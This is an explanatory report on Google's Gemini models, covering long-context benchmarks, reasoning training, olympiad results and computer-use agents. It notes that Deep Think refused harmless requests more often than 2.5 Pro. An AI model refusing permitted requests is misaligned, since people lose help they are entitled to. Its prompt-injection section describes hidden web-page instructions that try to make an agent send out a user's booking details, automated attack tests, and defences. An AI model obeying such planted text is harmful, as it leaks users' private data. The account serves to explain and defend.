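*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2024) is a benchmark that tests more than retrieval. It has 13 tasks, with 500 examples at each length from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Some tasks hide several needles or add decoys. In another, lines such as "X1 = 12345", "X2 = X1" and "X3 = X2" are scattered through the text, and the model has to list every name that stands for 12345. In others, the model has to find the most frequent words in a long list, or answer a question when the relevant passage is mixed in with irrelevant ones.

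Gemini 1.5 Pro did best of the 17 models. Its average score fell only from 96.7% at 4,000 tokens to 94.4% at 128,000, while GPT-4 fell from 96.6% to 81.2% and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B from 96.5% to 66.6%. This is the best independent evidence that Google's advantage in 2024 was real. But Hsieh and colleagues tested only up to 128,000 tokens, an eighth of Gemini's window, and warned that they had not checked whether scores on these artificial tasks predict performance on real ones.

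In most of these tasks, the question repeats words from the passage that answers it. Modarressi and colleagues removed this overlap in *NoLiMa* (2025), short for "no literal matching". In an example given in *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the model reads that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House and must answer which character has been to Dresden. It can't find the sentence by searching for "Dresden", so it has to know that the opera house is there.

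Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about 93% on NoLiMa with very short texts but 48% at 32,000 tokens, a length at which it had scored 95.9% on RULER. Modarressi and colleagues suggest that attention has trouble picking out the right passage in a long text when the passage shares no words with the question. The problem persists in small models. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, a freely downloadable model, scored 36.7% at 4,000 tokens and 17.2% at 32,000, and introduces a technique that raised the second score to 29.1%.

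Even when a model retrieves everything it needs, its accuracy falls as the input grows, according to *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025). Questions about a whole collection of documents are harder still, because the model has to combine evidence from all of them. On *CorpusQA* (2026), a benchmark of such questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.2 with 128,000 tokens and 50.7 with a million. It still scored far higher at that length than the other models that could take in a million tokens.

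### How well 2026 models use a long context

Google now reports results on a test called MRCR, which its researchers introduced with Gemini 1.5 and later built into a benchmark named Michelangelo. The model reads a long conversation in which a user has asked for many essays, poems and other texts. In the eight-needle version, eight of the requests are nearly identical, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a specific one of them, such as the third poem about the same subject. To do this, it has to track the order of the requests as well as find the subject.

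| Model | Average up to 128,000 tokens | At 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 84.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 77.3% | 26.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (July 2026) | 91.8% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | 97.0% | not listed |

The scores for the first three models come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), and the last from its *Gemini 3.7 Flash*. Scores improved quickly at both lengths in half a year. Still, 3.6 Flash failed nearly half the test at the full length of its window, and Google left the million-token row out of the results table for its successor.

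At least two rivals did better at that length. GPT-5.5 scored 74.0% on texts between 512,000 and one million tokens, according to CodingFleet, which cites OpenAI's figures. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at one million, but its successor, Opus 4.7, scored only 32.2%. OpenAI uses its own version of the test and averages over a range of lengths, so a small difference from Google's scores would mean little, but a 20-point lead over 3.6 Flash is probably real.

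Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, gave models a list of random strings of letters, about 128,000 tokens long, and asked for five neighbouring "words" that met a condition. A short computer program could do this instantly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with each model set to reason at length.

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
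|---|---|---|---|
| Find five words that contain given letters | 93 | 87 | 95 |
| Find five words in alphabetical order | 43 | 97 | 62 |
| The same, with eight near-misses scattered through the list | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The same, with the near-misses close to the answer | 64 | 98 | 70 |
| Find the longest run in alphabetical order | 2 | 23 | 12 |

The near-misses were runs with two words swapped. When Jain and Velingker put them next to the answer, the models did better than with no near-misses, perhaps because they could use the cluster to find the answer. Scores were low partly because the models often used up their limit of 16,000 output tokens. With a limit of 128,000, GPT-5.4's score on the plain alphabetical task rose from 62% to 92%. It then fell to 10% when the list contained more but shorter words, with the total number of tokens unchanged. The number of places to search can therefore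 matter more than the length in tokens.

Qin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with more natural material. They collected 6,550 questions on texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and measured how widely the evidence for each answer was scattered. If *L* is the length of the text, *S* the number of tokens of evidence and *H* the distance from the start of the first piece of evidence to the end of the last, then

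$$\text{dispersion}=\frac{H-S}{L-S}$$

In a text of 100,000 tokens with two relevant passages of 500 tokens each, dispersion is 0.01 if the passages and the gap between them cover 2,000 tokens, and 0.80 if they cover 80,000.

Across four models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, scores were 1.1 points lower on the longer texts within a task than on the shorter ones when the evidence was close together, and 2.0 points lower when it was scattered. Both drops are small, though Qin and colleagues call the second one sharp. Current models seem to cope fairly well with ordinary questions about texts of this length. The collapses in Jain and Velingker's results came on tasks where the model had to check nearly every word.

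Chroma's *Context Rot* reached a more pessimistic conclusion after testing 18 models, including Gemini 2.5. The models became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks such as copying a list of repeated words. Chroma has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells databases that pick out relevant passages for a model, though the other tests also support it.

### What rivals offer, and what people use it for

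Google's main models had larger context windows than its rivals' main models for about two years. In February 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* still listed three rival models as unable to take the million-token test. By March, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offered million-token windows, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a blog post. Qin and colleagues write that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and the Chinese model GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download, now have windows of that size.

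Google has not kept extending the context window. According to Google's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, the September 2026 model accepts 1,048,576 tokens. That is about half of what 1.5 Pro accepted in 2024. Argon's new limit of a million tokens applies to the model's output.

9to5Google (2024) reported that early customers for 1.5 Pro included a fast-food retailer, an insurer, a financial institution and a sports company that analysed a player's swing on video. Programmers used it to search large codebases for bugs. Google DeepMind suggests using Gemini 3.6 Flash for coding and business processes that last several weeks. In such work, the record of what the model has already done fills much of the context window.

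## How did Gemini models learn to reason before answering?

Since December 2024, Gemini models have generated reasoning before answering, which takes up part of their context window. Google trained them to do this with reinforcement learning on problems, many of which had answers that software could check. The first of these models was small and experimental. The next, 2.5 Pro, was probably the best model available to the public until OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. In July 2025, a version of Deep Think, which follows several lines of reasoning at once, reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The version in Google's app did much worse on the same problems.

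### The first thinking model

Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on 19 December 2024, three months after OpenAI's o1, the first widely used reasoning model. Google's documentation described it as trained to write out its thinking process as part of its response (Willison, 2024, *Gemini 2.0 Flash “Thinking mode”*). When Willison gave it a harder variant of the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a lettuce across a river, it wrote 2,277 tokens, or roughly 1,700 words.

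Willison also gave the model a picture of a circle of radius 3 and a right-angled triangle with its right angle at the circle's centre, and asked for the area of the overlap. It correctly answered 9π/4, a quarter of the circle's area. It did worse at drawing a pelican on a bicycle. The bicycle looked more like a pram, and the end of the model's reasoning ran into the code for the drawing, so Willison had to repair the code by hand.

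The model accepted at most 32,000 tokens and produced only text. Unlike o1, it showed users all of its reasoning as it worked, according to Maginative. An update in January 2025 improved its reasoning and lengthened its context window, according to *Gemini Thinks Faster*.

Google later made the reasoning harder to see. In May 2025, its API began providing "thought summaries", which rearrange the raw text under headings and pick out key details, according to *Gemini 2.5*, Google's post on that month's updates. Google presented this as a clearer format, but a programmer looking for the step where an answer went wrong now has to work from a summary of the reasoning.

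### Why writing out the steps helps

A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If it has to answer "What is 47 × 86?" immediately, all the arithmetic has to fit into the few passes through the network that produce the digits of the answer. If it can write out intermediate steps first, it can calculate 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, then add them to get 4,042. Each step is easy, and the model can reuse earlier results from its own text. It can also correct a mistake or try another approach.

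*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on this generation, also argues that answering immediately limited how much computation earlier Gemini models could use on a problem. The newer models can run the network tens of thousands of times before they begin the answer.

A model without special training can reason in writing if someone asks it to, as Gemini 1.0 Ultra did on MMLU, but not very reliably. Reinforcement learning makes it better at this. Google has not published its exact method. A common version works like this:

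1. The model receives a problem with a known answer, or a programming task with tests, and attempts it several times.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives it a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Training software compares each reward with the average for that problem.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that attempts with above-average rewards, including all their reasoning, become more likely, and the others less likely.
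5. The process repeats with many other problems.

If the model makes *k* attempts *y<sub>i</sub>* at problem *x* and receives rewards *r<sub>i</sub>* with average *r̄*, the change to its parameters *θ* is proportional to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

The last factor is the direction in which to move the parameters to make attempt *i* more likely. Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

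Nobody has to write worked solutions for this training, since the program checks only the result. But a lucky guess after faulty reasoning earns the same reward as a sound argument. Many tasks, such as writing a good summary, also have no answer that a program can check. For Gemini 2.5, Google combined checkable rewards with ratings by other models. According to the *Gemini 2.5* report, Google also used more computation for reinforcement learning than before and included tasks that require using tools over several steps.

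Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was a separate model, but Google built thinking into the whole 2.5 generation. A 2.5 model can think about pictures, sound or a very long document. It can also alternate between thinking and searching the web, using the results of one search to choose the next.

### How much better the models became

The table compares the final versions of the Gemini 2.5 models, from June 2025, with their predecessors, which answered immediately. AIME is an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number, GPQA Diamond has difficult multiple-choice science questions, LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and SimpleQA has short factual questions. The scores come from Google's technical report.

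| Test | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 29.7% | 72.0% | 17.5% | 88.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 65.2% | 82.8% | 58.1% | 86.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.1% | 59.3% | 29.7% | 74.2% |
| SimpleQA | 29.9% | 26.9% | 24.9% | 54.0% |

Thinking does not account for all of this, because Google also improved the data, the architecture and the rest of the training. But the pattern suggests that thinking helps more with reasoning than with recall. Flash gained 42 points on competition mathematics and lost three on SimpleQA, which tests whether a model remembers facts. Pro did improve a lot on SimpleQA, but probably because the underlying model knew more.

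### Thinking budgets

Thinking makes answers slower and more expensive, and many questions don't need it. Google trained the 2.5 models to adjust the length of their reasoning to the difficulty of the task. *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Flash* (Doshi, 2025) gives examples that need increasing amounts of reasoning, starting with translating "thank you" into Spanish, which needs little, then finding the probability that two dice add up to 7, and finally calculating the maximum stress in a loaded steel beam.

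Programmers can also set a thinking budget, the maximum number of tokens the model may use for reasoning. For 2.5 Flash, the budget could range from 0, which turned thinking off, to 24,576. The model often uses far fewer tokens than the budget allows.

In its technical report, Google wrote that accuracy on AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and GPQA Diamond rose significantly as the thinking budget grew. It also reported that Gemini Deep Research, an agent that searches the web before answering, scored 26.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, and 32.4% with more computation.

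Whether a larger budget is worth paying for depends on how many more right answers it brings. During the preview, Google charged $3.50 per million output tokens for 2.5 Flash with thinking on, according to Particle.news' *Google Debuts Gemini 2.5 Flash with Hybrid Reasoning Controls*. Suppose the model answers 1,000 mathematics questions, using its whole budget on each one and then writing a 500-token answer. The accuracy figures in this example are invented.

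| | Budget of 1,000 tokens | Budget of 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per question | 1,500 | 16,500 |
| Cost of 1,000 questions | $5.25 | $57.75 |
| Right answers (assumed) | 500 | 750 |
| Average cost per right answer | 1.05 cents | 7.7 cents |

The larger budget costs $52.50 more and produces 250 more right answers, so each additional right answer costs 21 cents. That is very little for fixing a bug that would take a programmer an hour, but a lot for sorting customer emails. With thinking off, Google charged $0.60 per million output tokens, and 1,000 answers would have cost 30 cents.

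### Where 2.5 Pro stood at launch

Google released 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March 2025. Kavukcuoglu (2025) announced in the launch post, *Gemini 2.5*, that the model had entered the LMArena ranking in first place "by a significant margin". Soon afterwards it had a rating of 1,437, against 1,406 for the newest GPT-4o and 1,402 for xAI's Grok 3, according to *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*. A 31-point lead is large for that ranking, but it means people preferred 2.5 Pro's answers to GPT-4o's only about 54% of the time.

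According to the same article, Google compared 2.5 Pro with OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4.5, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on 12 benchmarks, and 2.5 Pro came first on seven. The table shows some of its wins and losses, with figures from Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) and Research & Development World.

| Test | 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | Rival |
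|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 18.8% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 8.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 86.7% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 49.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.0% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 78.2% |
| MMMU (questions about images) | 81.7% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 75.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 70.4% | o3-mini, 74.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 63.8% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 70.3% |
| SimpleQA | 52.9% | GPT-4.5, 62.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly ahead in mathematics and on academic questions. Its lead on GPQA Diamond disappears if Claude is allowed several attempts, with which Claude scored 84.8%. Grok 3 scored 93.3% on AIME when the most common of its 64 answers to each question was counted.

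The most important loss for programmers was on SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models repair real software. Gemini 2.5 Pro trailed by 6.5 points, but the gap is only a rough guide because each company ran the test with its own supporting software. Google's software had the model make several attempts and choose among them. With a single attempt, the June version of 2.5 Pro scored 59.6%.

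OpenAI's o3 soon overtook the March version, scoring higher on five of the seven tests for which Google later listed both models, including Humanity's Last Exam, AIME and SWE-bench Verified. Google's May update raised the LiveCodeBench score from 70.4% to 75.6% but lowered the AIME score from 86.7% to 83.0%. The June version then beat o3 on four of the seven tests. Google DeepMind listed its price as $10 per million output tokens, compared with $40 for o3 and $75 for Claude Opus 4.

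### What Deep Think adds

Google announced Deep Think at its developer conference in May 2025 and gave an experimental version to selected users in June. An ordinary thinking model follows one line of reasoning, and although it can backtrack, an early wrong idea may shape everything after it. Deep Think uses what Google calls parallel thinking, in which it produces several hypotheses at once, criticizes them, and can combine or revise them before answering.

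A simple calculation shows what this could gain. If one line of reasoning solves a problem 30% of the time and eight lines succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-0.7^8\approx 0.94$$

That only helps if the model can recognize which line is right. If it picks one of the eight at random, it is right only 30% of the time. For a question with a short answer, it could take the most common answer, as Google did with Gemini 1.0 on MMLU. But two proofs of the same theorem may have nothing in common, so the model has to judge the arguments instead of counting matching answers. The lines also aren't fully independent, since lines from the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

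According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), Google trained Deep Think with new reinforcement learning techniques on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data. It also gave the model a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems. Google did not disclose how many lines of reasoning run in parallel, whether they exchange information, how the model chooses or combines them, or how much computation an answer takes.

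The model card compares Deep Think with three other models, all without tools:

| Test | Deep Think | 2.5 Pro | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 34.8% | 21.6% | 20.3% | 25.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 99.2% | 88.0% | 88.9% | 91.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 87.6% | 74.2% | 72.0% | 79.0% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 60.7% | 31.6% | 16.7% | 21.4% |

Deep Think's lead on the olympiad problems is more impressive because it had one attempt, while the other models' scores are the best of 32. But each of its attempts contains several lines of reasoning. Without knowing how many, nobody outside Google can tell whether Deep Think used the same amount of computation better or used more. Deep Think also refused harmless requests more often than 2.5 Pro did.

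### Gold-medal level at the olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly competition for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. Students must write full proofs, and about 8% of them win gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that an advanced version of Deep Think solved five of the six problems perfectly in July 2025, scoring 35 of 42 points. The model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the competition's 4.5-hour limit.

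The olympiad's coordinators graded the proofs by the same criteria as the students' work. Gregor Dolinar, the olympiad's president, confirmed the score and said that graders found most of the solutions easy to follow. The coordinators reviewed only the answers and did not examine the model or how Google had run it, so there is no outside account of how much computation it used.

Google had reached its silver-medal result in 2024 very differently. Two specialized systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four problems and scored 28 points. Human experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, which let a computer check every step of a proof. The computation then took two to three days.

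A great advantage of formal proofs is that a system can keep trying until the checker accepts one. Deep Think had no such checker in 2025, so an error in its reasoning could have gone unnoticed until a human grader found it. But it did not need people to translate problems into formal language, and the same methods could in principle help with problems outside mathematics.

An experimental OpenAI model also scored 35 points. According to Willison (2025), it solved the same five problems as Google's model and failed on the sixth too, and OpenAI announced its result two days before Google did.

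Google gave customers a different version of the model in the Gemini app from the one that won gold. The app version scored 60.7% according to its model card, or about 25 points, which is enough for bronze. Google describes the training of both versions in nearly the same words. The contest version also had general tips on olympiad problems in its instructions, and it probably used far more computation, though Google has not explained the difference.

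In September 2025, another advanced version of Deep Think reached gold-medal level at the world finals of the main programming contest for university students, according to Lin and Cheng's *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (2025).

### From competitions to open problems

The olympiad soon became too easy to separate the best systems. In July 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI to get full marks, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). A system from Huawei also got every problem right, according to *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (ABC Color, 2026).

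By then Google was working on problems that no person had solved, and it had returned to formal proofs. Its system AlphaProof Nexus has a language model write a proof in Lean, checks the proof by computer, and returns any errors to the model for revision. A fuller version coordinates several agents and can use AlphaProof, the specialized system from 2024. In results published in *Science* in October 2026, AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of 353 open problems connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős, including two that had been open for more than 50 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, according to 张 (2026), in *挑战厄多斯难题，批量解决44个开放数学猜想，“深度思维”用AI探索科研级别数学问题*.

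Those are success rates of 2.5% and 9%, on problems that human mathematicians had either failed to solve or overlooked. The simplest version of the system, which relied mainly on a commercial language model and Lean, solved the same nine Erdős problems but needed more computation on the harder ones. This suggests that the general model contributed most of the mathematical ability and the specialized parts mainly saved computation.

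In December 2026, agents running on an unreleased version of Gemini 4 proved part of a conjecture that Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra made in 1984. Google DeepMind and the mathematician Carlo Pagano posted the proof and a companion paper on 2 and 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*).

The conjecture concerns number systems in which a number can split into basic factors in more than one way. Among ordinary whole numbers, 6 factors only as 2 × 3, but if √−5 is allowed, it also factors as (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). Mathematicians measure how badly unique factorization fails with a finite structure called the class group. Cohen and Lenstra predicted how many elements of this group, on average, give the identity element when five copies are combined. For number systems built on the square root of a negative number, the predicted average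 was exactly 2.

The agents proved that the average is 2. The starting point always counts as one such element, and the total can only be 1, 5, 25 or a higher power of 5, so an average of 2 means that at most a quarter of these number systems have any others. Mathematicians had settled the corresponding question for three in 1971. For five, they had been unable to show even that the average stays below some fixed limit, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). The main paper is 191 pages long. One of the agent systems wrote the paper's central theorem and proof in Lean, and they passed the computer check.

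## How well do Gemini models act as agents on computers?

Gemini models can operate websites, phones and, since June 2026, desktop computers, but they still fail many tasks, and a malicious web page can mislead them. In October 2025, a special version of Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about two thirds of the tasks in one outside test of web browsing and four fifths in another, beating models from OpenAI and Anthropic in both. Google has since shut down its first browser agent and moved the technology into its API and the Gemini app, where some of it is now free.

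### What an agent needs that a chatbot doesn't

Google announced Gemini 2.0 in December 2024 as a model for a new "agentic era". In *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, Pichai described agentic models as ones that "think multiple steps ahead, and take action on your behalf, with your supervision". Unlike a chatbot, which only has to write a reply, an agent has to do something, see what happened and continue from there, sometimes hundreds of times.

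A language model can only produce tokens, so it needs other software to carry out actions. A programmer gives the model a list of functions, with the name, purpose and inputs of each. To use one, the model writes a request in a fixed format, for example a call to a weather function with "Oslo" as the input. Ordinary software runs the function and puts the result into the context window, and the model continues from there. Gemini 2.0 Flash could call Google Search, run code and use functions that outside programmers supplied.

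Many websites and programs offer no such functions, so an agent has to work from the picture on the screen. It must recognize a button and also know exactly where it is.

Long tasks are harder than short ones because each step is another chance to make a mistake. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from an error, it completes a 50-step task about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 98% per step, that falls to 36%. Agents do better if they notice a mistake on the screen and correct it.

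An agent also has to remember what it has done. At the rates in Google's token guide, a 1,440-by-900-pixel screenshot takes at least about 1,000 tokens. After 500 steps, the screenshots alone would fill half of a million-token context window, so the surrounding software usually has to delete or summarize old material. In December 2024, Project Astra, Google's prototype of a live assistant, could remember up to ten minutes of a session and some earlier conversations.

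### One turn of the loop

Google released the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model as a preview on 7 October 2025. It is 2.5 Pro with extra post-training for controlling screens. Google's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025) demonstrates it on a task for a pet spa. The user asks the model to go through a sign-up page, enter every pet that lives in California as a guest in the spa's customer database, and then book a follow-up visit with a particular specialist on 10 October, any time after 8 a.m.

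The model never touches the browser itself. The developer writes a program that runs a loop, which Google's *Computer use*, the documentation for programmers, sets out step by step:

1. The program sends the model the user's request, a screenshot and, for the 2.5 model, a history of recent actions.
2. The model proposes an action, such as a click, some typing or a scroll. It gives positions on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, whatever the size of the screen. To click on the field for the pet's name, it might answer "click" with the position (450, 120).
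3. A separate safety system looks at the proposed action and allows it, blocks it or asks for the user's confirmation.
4. If the action may go ahead, the program carries it out. On a screen of 1,440 by 900 pixels, it clicks 648 pixels from the left and 108 from the top.
5. The program takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model with the address of the current page, and the model proposes the next action.

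One turn of the loop might just put the cursor in a text box, and the next might type the pet's name. The loop continues until the model finishes the task, an error occurs, or the user or the safety system stops it.

If the spa required a deposit, the program would have to wait for a person to approve the payment. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025), the program must also get confirmation before sending messages, opening health or financial records, or changing files, and Google's terms forbid developers to bypass confirmation where it is required. Since Gemini 3, the models attach a short explanation to each action, so a person watching can see what a click is for.

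### How the Computer Use model scored

The model card compares the Computer Use model with three rivals. Online-Mind2Web and WebVoyager consist of tasks on real websites, AndroidWorld tests phone use, and OSWorld tests desktop computer use. Browserbase, which runs web browsers for AI agents, made the comparisons in the first two rows.

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent |
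|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (Browserbase) | 65.7% | 55.0% | 61.0% | 44.3% |
| WebVoyager (Browserbase) | 79.9% | 71.4% | 69.4% | 61.0% |
| AndroidWorld (Google DeepMind) | 69.7% | 56.0% | 62.1% | no access |
| OSWorld (each company's own figure) | not supported | 61.4% | 42.2% | 38.1% |

Browserbase's results are the most useful because every model attempted the same tasks on the same websites on the same day, and people judged whether each attempt succeeded. Gemini's lead on WebVoyager is fairly convincing. Its 4.7-point lead over Sonnet 4 on Online-Mind2Web could be partly luck, because that benchmark has only 300 tasks.

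Scores depend heavily on the choice of tasks and software. The same Gemini model scored 88.9% on WebVoyager in Google's own run, nine points more than in Browserbase's. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025) explains that many of the original 643 tasks had gone out of date, such as finding a flight on a day in February 2024. Google changed the dates and dropped the tasks that were still impossible, leaving 559. Other companies dropped different tasks, and Google DeepMind warns that this makes self-reported scores hard to compare. The warning also applies to the 83.5% that Google announced in 2024 for its browser agent, Project Mariner.

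The results for the two Claude models are another reason for caution. The newer Sonnet 4.5 scored six points below Sonnet 4 on Online-Mind2Web and AndroidWorld but 19 points above it on OSWorld. For AndroidWorld, Google had to adapt Anthropic's tool to a phone by adding functions and telling the model which of its usual actions wouldn't work, and a different adaptation might have produced a different ranking.

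Google's lead in October 2025 therefore covered browsers and probably phones, but its model could not yet control a desktop computer. In June 2026, Google built computer use for all three into Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model. *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* (Quiros, 2026) described its performance on such tasks as Google's best yet. However, The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* reported that Google had published no scores comparing the new model with the older Computer Use model.

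### Gemini plays Pokémon

Web tasks usually take minutes. In March 2025, Joel Zhang, an independent developer, started a much longer test, a live stream of Gemini 2.5 Pro playing the 1990s video game *Pokémon Blue*. The player explores towns and caves, trains a team of creatures and has to win a long series of battles. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes the run in detail.

Gemini finished the game after 813 hours. Zhang changed the software around the model as problems came up, so this first run's result partly reflects his work on that software. A second run, with a newer version of 2.5 Pro and software that Zhang left unchanged, took 406.5 hours. Most people need a few dozen hours, though Gemini's totals include the time it spent generating its reasoning.

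The model had a lot of help from Zhang's software, often called scaffolding or a harness:

- It read the game's memory and gave Gemini the important facts as text, including the player's position and the type of each nearby square.
- It kept a map of every square the player had explored and how often the player had been there.
- It condensed older parts of the history into summaries.
- It let the main model call two other copies of 2.5 Pro with special instructions. One planned routes, some of them 50 moves long or more, and the other solved puzzles that involve pushing boulders.

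2.5 Pro needed the text from the game's memory because it was poor at reading the Game Boy's screen. When Zhang removed the pictures for part of the game, the model played about as well as before. The run is therefore good evidence that Gemini could pursue a goal for weeks, but it provides little evidence about whether the model could operate an unfamiliar program from screenshots.

The agent's most important failure was that it tended to repeat past actions instead of making new plans when its history grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, only a tenth of its context window. Google called this observation anecdotal, and it comes from one game with one harness, but it fits the long-context tests in which models found facts in a long text more reliably than they reasoned about them. It also means that a bigger window alone would not have improved the agent.

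False beliefs were another problem. In *Pokémon Blue*, a thirsty guard blocks a road until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake, the guard wants tea, an item that doesn't exist in the original. Gemini had apparently learned about the remake in training, and it spent many hours looking for the tea. Such a mistake could last because the model wrote it into its goals and summaries, then later read it there and treated it as fact. For the second run, Zhang told the model to disregard what it knew about the game and play like a newcomer.

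Gemini also played worse when its team was close to defeat. Its reasoning repeatedly mentioned the need to heal or escape, and it stopped using the route planner for long stretches. The technical report compares this behavior to panic.

### Prompt injection

An attacker can mislead an agent by putting instructions in a web page that it reads, which is called prompt injection. For example, if a user asks an agent to compare hotels, one hotel's page might contain a line, invisible to human visitors, that tells AI agents to send the user's booking details to a stranger. This works because the model receives the user's request and the page's contents in the same stream of tokens and has to work out which instructions to follow. Prompt injection is more dangerous for an agent than for a chatbot because an agent with access to the user's email can send the details instead of just giving a bad answer.

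Google's Gemini 2.5 technical report describes tests in which automated attackers repeatedly rewrote a hidden instruction to try to make the model reveal a user's private information. The 2.5 models generally resisted better than Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google credited to training on examples of such attacks. But the attackers still succeeded in a considerable share of the scenarios, and an attacker on the real web can also keep trying and needs only one attempt to succeed.

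Google has published less about computer use specifically. The 2025 model card names prompt injection as a risk and lists safeguards, but gives no success rate for attacks. Quiros wrote that Google had trained 3.5 Flash against injections aimed at computer use, and The Next Web reported that no published research or attack tests supported the claim.

Google therefore combines several safeguards. Developers can have software scan each screenshot for hidden instructions and automatically stop the task if it finds any. Google also advises them to run the agent on an isolated machine, where a successful attack can do less damage. The scan is off by default, so an agent's safety depends partly on its developer.

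### What became of Google's agents

Google presented three agent prototypes with Gemini 2.0. One of them, Project Mariner, was a Chrome extension that could type, scroll and click in the active tab, and asked before it bought anything. In the Gemini 2.0 announcement, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu acknowledged that Mariner was slow and not always accurate.

In March 2026, Google moved some of Mariner's staff to higher-priority projects, according to The Decoder's *Google pulls back on browser AI*, which cites Wired. Google shut Mariner down on 4 May, announcing that its technology had "voyaged to other Google products" (notice reprinted in APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week*, 2026). Users could try Gemini Agent, a feature of the Gemini app, instead.

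Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026) gives two reasons why Google ended the project. Processing constant screenshots takes a lot of computation, and users were turning to agents such as Claude Code, which edit files and write programs directly instead of clicking buttons on a screen. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was also retreating from its browser-based ChatGPT Agent.

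Project Astra could talk with a user about whatever a phone's camera showed. Google brought that ability to the Gemini app's voice mode in 2025, and still listed Astra among its experiments in May 2026.

The third prototype, Jules, takes a problem reported in a software project, plans a fix and changes the code for a programmer to review. Google opened it to the public in May 2025 and ended the test phase that August.

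Google's main tool for coding agents is now Antigravity, which it launched with Gemini 3 in November 2025. A programmer can give several agents separate jobs and check the plans and screenshots they produce. Google added Gemini 4 Argon to Antigravity in October 2026 for Pro subscribers, according to *Gemini 4 Argon is now rolling out to Google's Antigravity* (Schoon, 2026). At the end of November, Google published *How agents are reshaping software engineering* (Schneider, 2026), in which Varun Mohan, who leads Antigravity, discusses agents and the Gemini 4 models.

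Antigravity's harness also runs Gemini Spark, a personal agent that Google introduced in May 2026. Spark runs on Google's servers, so it keeps working after the user closes their laptop. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) gives the example of checking credit card statements every month for new or hidden subscription fees. Google designed Spark to ask before it spends money or sends an email.

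Google first released Spark to a small group of testers, then to subscribers in the United States on Ultra, its most expensive plan. In July, Google opened it to American Pro subscribers and to Ultra subscribers in most other countries, but not in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland or Nigeria, according to *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access* (Sharma, 2026).

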